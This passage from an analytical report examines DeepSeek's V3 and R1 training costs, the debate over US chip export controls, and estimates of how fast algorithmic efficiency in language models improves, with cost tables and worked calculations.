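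Amodei also argued that cheaper training leads companies to spend more, because a smarter model is so valuable that they put the whole saving into training a better one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expressed a similar view in a statement reproduced in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*. He congratulated DeepSeek, called the reaction to its costs overblown, and said that OpenAI would aggressively increase compute for both pre-training and reasoning.

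Both men worked for companies that were raising and spending billions on computing power, and Amodei had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before. He also relied partly on Anthropic's own training costs, which he gave only roughly. But the argument also came from outside the industry. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares the trend to Moore's law, the doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years. For decades, people could predict that chips would improve without knowing which company would improve them. Similarly, the paper argues, someone was going to achieve DeepSeek's savings, and the surprise was that a Chinese laboratory did it with a team educated almost entirely in China.

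### Access and performance effects

The claim that cheaper training leaves the large companies ahead rests on the access and performance effects. In the model that Pilz and colleagues set out, money buys operations and algorithms turn operations into performance:

performance = f<sub>algorithms</sub>( f<sub>hardware</sub>( investment ) )

Cheaper chips improve the inner function and better algorithms the outer one. Either improvement raises the performance that every level of investment can buy.

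Amodei's essay gives a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If this pattern continued up to 100 per cent and efficiency then improved tenfold several times, each improvement would give every project the result that previously required ten times its budget.

| Tenfold improvements so far | $1 million project | $10 million project | $100 million project |
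|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a capability requires solving 80 per cent of the tasks, the largest project reaches it after one improvement, the middle one after two and the smallest after three. This is the access effect. The performance effect is that all three projects keep getting better, so the largest is still 40 points ahead of the smallest after two improvements.

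The lead disappears only when the largest project reaches the performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and more compute makes little difference. Leaders can also lose ground without a hard ceiling if each extra unit of compute improves performance less than the last. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) later based a forecast on these diminishing returns, in which "meek" models trained with modest resources gradually approach the best ones.

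Rising budgets have the opposite effect. If the largest project in the example also spent ten times as much after the first improvement, it would go straight to 100 per cent. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

How much the remaining lead matters depends on what the model is used for. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model above some level of ability, and that model is still useful to the criminal when others have a better one, although the better one may help the defenders. But in securities trading, a trader with a slightly better model can take most of the profit. The same efficiency gain can therefore make AI much harder to control without bringing the follower any closer to winning a race.

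### Chips still limit DeepSeek

Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to judge the controls because they work with a delay. Existing Chinese data centres held tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres. If the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips for training, the controls would seriously hold back Chinese development.

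They added that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to run models for customers and other purposes. A company short of chips can still concentrate them on one impressive model, but it will struggle to serve millions of users or generate large amounts of training data. Winter-Levy similarly distinguished two claims about export controls. R1 cast doubt on the hope that they could stop China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more modest claim that they slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and armed forces.

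The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) offers the analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to make cars go ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. The foundation expected the American lead in hardware to become clear and compound as new chips arrived and China's stockpiled ones aged.

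An UnHerd (2025) article arguing that the chip controls had backfired complained that defenders of sanctions can always ask for more time. The complaint has some force, because R1 alone could not show whether the controls were useless or had not yet had time to work. A strong Chinese model was to be expected in January 2025 in either case. The argument for more time is testable only if it includes a date, and some of its supporters gave one. The Foundation for American Innovation named 2025 to 2027 as the decisive period, and Amodei named 2026 to 2027. Sheehan proposed an earlier test, which was whether DeepSeek could match o3, OpenAI's already announced successor to o1.

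None of these authors had an obvious financial stake in the controls. But Heim's research at RAND focuses on using compute to govern AI, so evidence that compute matters less would make much of his work less relevant.

### Following is cheaper than leading

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* collects arguments that DeepSeek benefited from coming second. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks said that OpenAI's proof that the approach worked "did most of the heavy lifting". A laboratory that knows roughly which direction to take and which dead ends to avoid can skip years of failed experiments. Hendrycks thought useful details had also leaked through conversations in San Francisco. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the general point in December that copying something you know works is relatively easy.

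A participant in a closed meeting of Chinese investors on 26 January estimated that followers need about a tenth of the compute that explorers do. The speaker added that explorers still have to train many models, and that without their spending the next advance might not happen. On this view, R1's cost is weak evidence of what it costs to advance the frontier. Nor is it a reason to expect DeepSeek to take the lead, because a follower's savings depend on another lab having gone first.

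But other companies could also have followed OpenAI. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, points out that DeepSeek was the first to match o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All three had much more money and had seen OpenAI's announcement. Second Thoughts suggests that some of the large companies already had comparable models and were in less of a hurry to release them. Google had released an experimental reasoning model, but much of the other evidence was rumour. If the rumours are set aside, the advantage of following explains R1's low cost better than it explains why DeepSeek matched o1 before richer companies did.

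Altman and the investors had their own reasons to make these claims. A company that sells access to the leading models benefits if people see its rivals as imitators. The Chinese investors had less reason to play down a Chinese success, so their agreement is somewhat more persuasive, although the tenfold figure came without a published calculation.

### Capable AI among many actors

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected R1 to spread reasoning ability widely. In *Import AI 397*, Clark (2025) found the smaller models DeepSeek had made by training existing open models on 800,000 examples more striking than R1 itself. Anyone with a good base model could now do the same. Governments that wanted to control such systems would therefore have to control the websites that reveal a model's reasoning, as well as chips and electricity. Even that would come too late for models of R1's level,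 because R1 was already on the internet. Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* concluded more broadly that other developers could quickly erase any American lead.

Clark's argument is strong for models at R1's level but weaker for later ones, because the recipe still depends on a capable base model and a strong teacher. The Foundation for American Innovation could therefore expect hundreds or thousands of open models at the level of 2024 and still predict a growing American lead. In The Diplomat's more radical future, small companies and middle powers join the competition at the frontier. Those who thought following the leaders was cheap could expect something in between, with many capable followers a few months behind a few expensive leaders.

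### A lead for whoever holds millions of chips

Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips, and he thought the state of the world would then depend on whether China got them too.

If China obtained millions of chips, Amodei expected a bipolar world in which both it and the United States had extremely powerful AI. He feared that China would then pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. AI could help build better AI, so a temporary lead in this unipolar world might become permanent.

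Amodei thought well-enforced export controls would determine which of the two worlds came about. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips worth about $1 billion. A country can hide purchases on that scale, but hiding $10 billion or $100 billion worth is much harder. In the ChinaTalk interview, he added that a two-year lead would allow American companies to spend perhaps six months of it making their systems safe.

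The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objects that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately. That would undermine the unipolar world even if the export controls worked perfectly, though a country short of chips could run far fewer copies of the stolen models. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* rejects the idea that the world has only these two choices.

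The two worlds also make Amodei's view hard to test. If Chinese models are still close behind in 2026, either chips matter less than he thought or China has found a way to get them. Only separate evidence about China's chip supply can show which explanation is right.

### Fast progress from software alone

If better algorithms can replace chips, AI should keep improving rapidly even without more computing power. Sanderson and colleagues took this possibility seriously because it would weaken any policy based on restricting hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example, since it was trained under export controls with 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours.

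V3 is an imperfect example of progress without new chips, because DeepSeek's computing power was limited but not fixed. Major innovations such as the transformer also depend on scale, which makes rapid progress without new chips less likely.

AI that does AI research could make software progress much faster. But this would not necessarily help the side with fewer chips, because running many copies of such an AI also takes computing power. Amodei expected the country with more chips to benefit.

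### Fewer chips or more use

Investors who sold Nvidia's shares after the release feared that cheap models would reduce the need for chips. Sheehan explained that this would happen if people wanted a fixed amount of AI, but that lower prices could also lead them to use much more. In CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan expected demand to rise because cheaper training would make more projects affordable. He also expected a chip shortage to stop China from offering its AI services globally.

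### Predictions through 2026

The table shows what each future implies through the end of 2026. Few commentators made a prediction for every indicator, so some entries are inferences from their arguments. An equals sign marks a prediction shared with at least one other future, and "open" means the future is compatible with more than one outcome. Training cost has two columns because the cost of matching an old model and the cost of building a new leading one can move in opposite directions.

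Matching an old model becomes cheaper in all six futures, so a low training cost for a model at o1's level helps distinguish between them only if it is far below the trend. The most informative outcomes are efficiency gains well above the trend, a fall in spending on the best models or on chips, and China falling further behind.

| Future | Cost of matching an old model | Cost of training the best new models | Efficiency gains | Chip-related delays in China | Chinese lag | Chip demand |
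|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI among many actors | Falls = | Open | On trend = | Few = | Short = | Open |
| Chips decide and China lacks them (unipolar) | Falls = | Rises = | On trend = | Growing = | Widens | Rises = |
| Chips decide and China gets them (bipolar) | Falls = | Rises = | On trend = | Few = | Short = | Rises = |
| Fast progress from software alone | Falls = | Stops rising | Above trend = | Few = | Short = | Open |
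| Chip spending collapses | Falls = | Falls | Above trend = | Few = | Open | Falls |
| Cheaper AI leads to more use | Falls = | Rises = | On trend = | Growing = | Open | Rises = |

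## What the training-cost figures counted

The figure of just under $6 million that made headlines after R1's release was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of training V3, R1's base model. DeepSeek first gave a cost for the step from V3 to R1 in September 2025, in the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature*. Both estimates cover only the training runs that produced the released models, and both price the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for $2 an hour each.

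### DeepSeek's two cost tables

The V3 rows below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the R1 rows from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
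| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Together the two models took 2.9 million chip-hours, or $5.87 million. The chip-hour figure is more reliable than the dollar figure, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and the rental price is an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour for chips of this kind. At those prices, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

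DeepSeek disclosed the main omission in the paragraph that gives V3's cost, stating that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. A less obvious omission is the cost of training an early R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The V3 table has no line for it. The R1 table counts only H800 time, so it leaves out the preparatory experiments on A100 chips.

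The $294,000 figure for R1 covered turning V3, a finished foundation model, into a reasoning model. A Reuters report carried by CTV News called it much lower than the figures for American rivals, and cited Sam Altman's remark that training foundation models had cost OpenAI "much more" than $100 million. The comparable DeepSeek figure is the cost of training V3.

Before DeepSeek published the R1 figure, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had withheld R1's compute because the number would have revealed how many chips it had. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for less than two weeks. This figure is self-reported, but it does not support their suspicion.

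Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, which was too high but not wildly so. The estimate was that close partly by luck. Epoch assumed 65,536 practice answers per training step, while DeepSeek used 512, so it overestimated the total number of answers about a hundredfold. It also assumed that chips run as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, when they probably ran much less efficiently, and that answers averaged 4,000 tokens, when they may have been longer. These differences would have offset most of the first error.

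### Checking the V3 figure

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating V3's cost. The published details make it possible to test this by working out how fast each chip must have run. By the usual formula of six operations per active parameter and token, V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the required speed is:

3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP / (2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations a second

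Epoch AI's calculation of 23 per cent utilisation assumes a rated speed of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is the rating of a slower version of the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, describes the faster SXM version. That version is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so about twice that with 8-bit numbers. At the higher speed, utilisation falls to 17 per cent.

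Either figure is easy to achieve. The reported hours would have been implausibly low if they had required the chips to run near their maximum speed. If DeepSeek had used five times as many hours, its chips would have run at 3 to 5 per cent of their rated speed, which is hard to believe of a team that worked so hard to keep them busy. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

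The sceptics' best argument was that V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI replied that Llama lacked many of V3's architectural improvements, and suspected that DeepSeek's data were better too. This is reasonable, but it means that anyone who accepts the cost figure also accepts that V3 was considerably more efficient than Llama, though not necessarily more efficient than the trend predicted.

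An independent estimate appears to confirm the hours almost exactly. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, calculated V3's training compute from the dimensions of the network:

operations per token = L × (6nd + 36d<sup>2</sup>)

L is the number of layers (61), d is the length of the vector that represents a token (7,168), and n is the length of the training texts. Press estimated a total of 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Assuming each chip performs 300 trillion operations a second, he calculated that this would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, but his inputs give about 2.7 million.

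The match is closer than it should be because two errors in Press's calculation partly offset each other. He set n at 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on texts of at most about 4,000 and used longer ones only in the short extension stage. He also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, whereas the usual convention counts two. Correcting both gives 247 billion operations per token, 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total, and about 3.4 million hours at his assumed speed. That is about a quarter above the reported pre-training time, which is still good agreement for such a rough method. The corrected count per token is very close to the 250 billion that Zhao and colleagues give. The simpler formula gives a result about a tenth lower because it leaves out the operations that compare each token with earlier ones.

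All these checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training text, 14.8 trillion tokens. Anyone can confirm V3's size from the published weights, but nobody outside DeepSeek can count the tokens used to train it. Training on twice as much text would have taken twice as many GPU-hours. Epoch AI considers the reported figure normal for a model of this scale, and no one seems to have produced evidence of a different one, so the reported cost of the final run is probably about right.

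### The experiments before the final run

DeepSeek could train V3 in one attempt because it had already tested the components. Zhao and colleagues explain that the team tried each technique extensively on small models, tuned it briefly at larger scale, and then combined everything in a single full run. DeepSeek never had to roll that run back to an earlier saved state.

Published experiments give a minimum for the computing power this testing used. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists five pieces of DeepSeek's own research that went into V3.

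| Research | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Mixture-of-experts design | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Training to fill gaps in text | 0.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Balancing experts with a bias | 0.03 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

These add up to 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a sixth of V3's pre-training. The list doesn't include DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training. The larger of the two test models resembled V2, which needs 155 billion FLOP per token. Training it on about a trillion tokens twice, once with 8-bit and once with 16-bit numbers, would have taken roughly another 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That brings the total to about a quarter of V3's pre-training, not counting experiments that failed or that DeepSeek never published.

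Other companies paid for some of the research. Meta's earlier experiments with multi-token prediction used more than twice as much compute as DeepSeek's own.

The same catalogue lists 36 innovations used in V3 and Llama 3, about half of which would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Its author, Peter Barnett, concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But DeepSeek's own contributions, apart from the bias method, were among the more compute-intensive on his list, and the compute used to develop such innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

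Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* gives a rule-of-thumb guess that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times the reported compute, which would be $11 million to $22 million. The guess comes from someone who trains open models at the research institute Ai2. The team there trained about 1,000 versions of one model, Tülu 3, before it was satisfied with the post-training recipe.

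### DeepSeek's chips and total spending

A company also has to own or rent its chips when no final run is under way. At the $30,000 market price that Interconnects gives for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. At the cost per chip that Zhao and colleagues give, the network connecting them would add about $9 million, which is more than the headline cost of V3. V3 occupied the cluster for only 57 days, so a rental price is a fair way to cost the run, but it doesn't show how much money a laboratory needs before it can attempt one.

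The best-known estimate for the whole company is from Patel and colleagues. They thought DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, and that operating them cost $944 million. They were confident that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history.

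These numbers are less well supported than the ones for V3. SemiAnalysis specialises in the chip industry and may have good contacts, but the public part of its article introduces the chip counts with "we believe", names no source, and refers readers to the firm's own model for details. Interconnects gives a range of 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalent chips, but it takes the upper figure from Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the counts. High-Flyer also used the chips, and their uses included trading and running models for customers as well as research.

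Interconnects also estimated that operating DeepSeek for a year cost closer to $500 million than to $5.5 million. It based this on the likely number of chips and the 139 technical authors on the V3 paper, but said it knew little about business costs in China.

DeepSeek has not published a total that would settle the matter. Zhao and colleagues write that the network used for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek first acknowledged that it also owned A100s in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper.

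According to the Reuters report on CTV News, American officials said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the export ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both had reasons to prefer their own version, since the officials were defending the controls and Nvidia wanted to sell more chips in China. Nvidia's reply also covers only the chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, as it reported, and still have had tens of thousands of other chips.

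### Final runs as a share of research compute

Better evidence on the relation between final runs and research arrived in January 2026, when two other Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu took each company's research spending on compute over a year and compared it with the cost of training the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. The delay allows for the time between paying for research and releasing a model. The companies didn't disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it:

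cost = FLOP / (rated speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The calculation was repeated 50,000 times with different plausible values for utilisation, price and any unknown training compute. For OpenAI, it used an earlier estimate of the company's 2024 spending.

| Company | Research compute in one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
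| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The exact shares are uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the company's share to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosure mainly covers computing services bought from others, so its true total may be higher and its share lower. The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Even with these uncertainties, all three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released.

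If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the $5.87 million for V3 and R1 would imply $26 million to $61 million of research compute. This estimate is rough, because the shares cover everything a company released in a year and DeepSeek may have been unusually economical.

Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 chips suggests a much larger total. Those chips would provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, of which V3 and R1 used 0.7 per cent. Even with DeepSeek's other models included, the share would be far below that at any of the three companies. Either the estimate is too high, or most of the chips were doing other work or hadn't arrived yet.

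| What the cost covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.3 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| Final runs of V3 and R1 | $5.9 million | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| V3's pre-training experiments | $11–22 million | Rule of thumb |
| All research compute for V3 and R1 | $26–61 million | Shares at three other companies |
| A year of operating DeepSeek | About $500 million | Rough guess from chips and staff |
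| Servers, partly shared with High-Flyer | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, without named sources |

### Which cost could tell the two views apart

The headline figure of $5.576 million was probably accurate, but it could not show whether algorithms or computing power drive AI progress. Both views allow for a cheap final training run once a laboratory has efficient methods. They differ largely in how much compute it takes to find those methods, and DeepSeek excluded that compute from the figure. The likelihood ratio for the figure alone is therefore close to 1.

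The compute used in the final run is more informative when compared with that of other final runs. Sanderson and colleagues compare V3's 2.8 million H800-hours with the 30.8 million H100-hours used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Most of this elevenfold difference comes from the number of operations per token, which Zhao and colleagues put at 250 billion for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. This is good evidence that V3 was efficient. But steady progress in algorithms would also produce gaps between newer and older designs, so the useful test is to compare V3's 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the compute of the models that the trend would have predicted for December 2024.

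The best cost measure for judging whether algorithms can replace chips would be the total research compute behind a result, including failed experiments. If DeepSeek spent $50 million on research compute, that would be 1 per cent of what OpenAI spent in 2024, and would be evidence against the view that compute sets the pace of progress. At $500 million, it would be 10 per cent, and DeepSeek would look more like a smaller version of its American rivals. The available estimates don't rule out either amount. Even a confirmed low total would be ambiguous, because a company that follows others can skip many of their experiments. A low total would be much stronger evidence if DeepSeek had reached o1's level before OpenAI did.

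## Whether the efficiency gain beat the trend

V3 came close to the best American models of mid-2024 with about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute. How unusual that was depends on how much compute such a model would have needed in December 2024 if methods had kept improving at their normal speed. Estimates of that speed differ by more than a factor of ten, and the answer also depends on the earlier model chosen for comparison.

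### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can measure efficiency gains by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, or by how much capability rises for a given amount of compute. In Epoch AI's example of the second approach, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on the knowledge test MMLU. Older GPT models show how much extra compute the same improvement would once have required, which implies that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year.

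Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect the two measures with one equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The central estimates are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, so the factor is exp(1.77), or about 6. A developer with fixed compute therefore gains about 0.3 units of capability a year. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

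The standard estimate in January 2025 was lower: the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or 2.8, a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) derived this estimate by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The statistical model assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Epoch AI's essay, whose author co-wrote the 2024 paper, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

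### Later estimates

Ho and colleagues' higher rate comes from a broader measure of capability. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then estimated k by comparing different-sized models from the same family, which share methods and data. Only three families had enough published data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The first two families give rates of about 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

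The highest well-known estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. It covers catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers have advantages. V3 was a case of catching up, so the catch-up rate is arguably the fairer comparison.

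MIRI's post combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several index scores, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The slope of the line shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The rates range from a factor of about 2 a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000 a year at a score of 45. Their median is 16, and an average with subjective weights is 57.

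The figure of 30,000 is not a believable rate of progress. The line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and methods almost certainly did not improve that much in a week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Without those two models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

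A more serious problem is that newer models often use more compute to answer. MIRI's post compares two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as much text during the tests, which cost roughly ten times as much to run. Part of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from shifting compute from training to use.

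| Estimate | Compute needed falls each year by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | 10 times | 2–50 |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16 or 57 times | 2–200 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI calculated the first with updated data, while the last two are 80 per cent intervals based partly on judgement. MIRI's interval is for its author's overall guess of 20 times a year.

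### Amodei's calculation at other rates

Amodei's guess of 4 times a year updated a 2020 estimate by his own team, which was 1.68. His figure is for cost and seems to include cheaper hardware, while the other estimates cover only compute. He then reasoned in three steps:

1. At 4 times a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost 3 to 4 times less by January 2025.
2. V3 was weaker than those models by about a factor of 2, meaning that the same methods would have produced a model of V3's quality with half the compute.
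3. A cost about 4 × 2 = 8 times lower would therefore have been normal.

The first step is slightly too favorable to his argument. At his rate, a saving of 3 to 4 times takes about 10 to 12 months, but the same essay describes V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he put the age difference at six months to a year. With a gap of 7 to 10 months, the normal saving is 4.5 to 6.3 times.

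The next table repeats the calculation at the other rates, keeping his factor of 2. For example, with a rate of 6 times a year and a gap of 10 months, the expected saving is 6<sup>10/12</sup> × 2 = 8.9.

| Rate of progress | 7-month gap | 10-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 times a year | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 2.8 times a year | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 times a year | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8 |
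| 6 times a year | 5.7 | 8.9 | 12 |
| 16 times a year | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 60 times a year | 22 | 61 | 120 |

Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it cost 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3's reported $5.6 million. That saving is larger than expected at the 2020 rate of efficiency improvement, and one to about two times what was expected at the rate that was standard in January 2025. It is in line with rates of 4 or 6 times a year, and smaller than expected at MIRI's rates, though those are the least certain.

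The result also depends on the factor of 2 for quality, which is the judgement of a competitor, Amodei, who called it generous to DeepSeek. If V3 had been as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every number in the table would halve, and against a trend of 4 times a year V3 would look above trend in most cases. The choice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet version makes a similar difference. Ho and colleagues score the June 2024 version at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97. With their value of k, that difference is equivalent to using about 2.6 times as much compute, which is more than Amodei's adjustment for quality.

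### The choice of baseline

V3 looked revolutionary compared with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had released openly. Llama needed about ten times as many operations per token as V3. Meta trained it on nearly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so its training also took about ten times as much compute. V3 performed at least as well and came out only five months later.

If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, it should improve by a factor of about 1.5 in five months. Even at a factor of 60 a year, the five-month gain should be only 5.5. On this comparison, V3 beat every estimate of the trend.

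But Llama 3.1 405B was a poor example of what methods could do in mid-2024. It used all its parameters on every token, and the commenter on MIRI's post said it was widely regarded as using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI's data fit that description, since the line that starts with this model falls by a factor of 210 a year, far faster than the median. A fair test would compare V3 with the most efficient earlier model of similar quality, but the likely candidates came from companies that keep their training compute secret.

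GPT-4 is a third baseline. It came out 21 months before V3 and reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about 18 times as much as V3. The table below compares the three baselines, with the saving relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided by Amodei's factor of 2.

| Baseline | V3's saving | Expected at 2.8 times a year | Expected at 4 | Expected at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7–10 months older | 1.8–4.5 | 1.8–2.4 | 2.2–3.2 | 2.8–4.5 |
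| GPT-4, 21 months older | About 18 | 6 | 11 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 5 months older | About 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The first two rows compare costs and the third compares compute. The GPT-4 row suggests a gain somewhat above the old trend and close to the newer estimates. It could overstate the gain from better methods because chips also became cheaper, or understate it because V3 was the better model. Across the three rows, V3 was probably on trend or up to about three times better. Only the comparison with Llama supports a much larger departure from the trend, and its baseline is the least suitable.

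R1 itself is harder to compare with the trend, because o1's training compute is secret. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models improved scores on some mathematics and science tests about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. o1 had already made this large jump four months before R1.

Later models also suggest that R1's efficiency was not exceptional. In MIRI's data, the lines for scores of 35 and 40 start on 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, so R1 was presumably the first model with a compute estimate to reach those scores. The training compute needed to reach them then fell at a rate of about 26 times a year for a score of 35 and 17 times a year for a score of 40. By September 2025, developers could match R1's scores with roughly a sixth to an eighth of its training compute. If R1 had been far ahead of the trend, later models should have taken much longer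 to beat it. Some developers had probably learned from DeepSeek's published methods, however, so this is not a clean test.

Ho and colleagues also looked for a sudden acceleration in the best models' capabilities. They found that the rate of progress had nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but dated the change to April 2024, nine months before R1. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none. It tested for only one change in speed, so it could have missed a smaller one in 2025. The result is still some evidence that R1 did not cause a general jump in efficiency.

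### Gains that depend on scale

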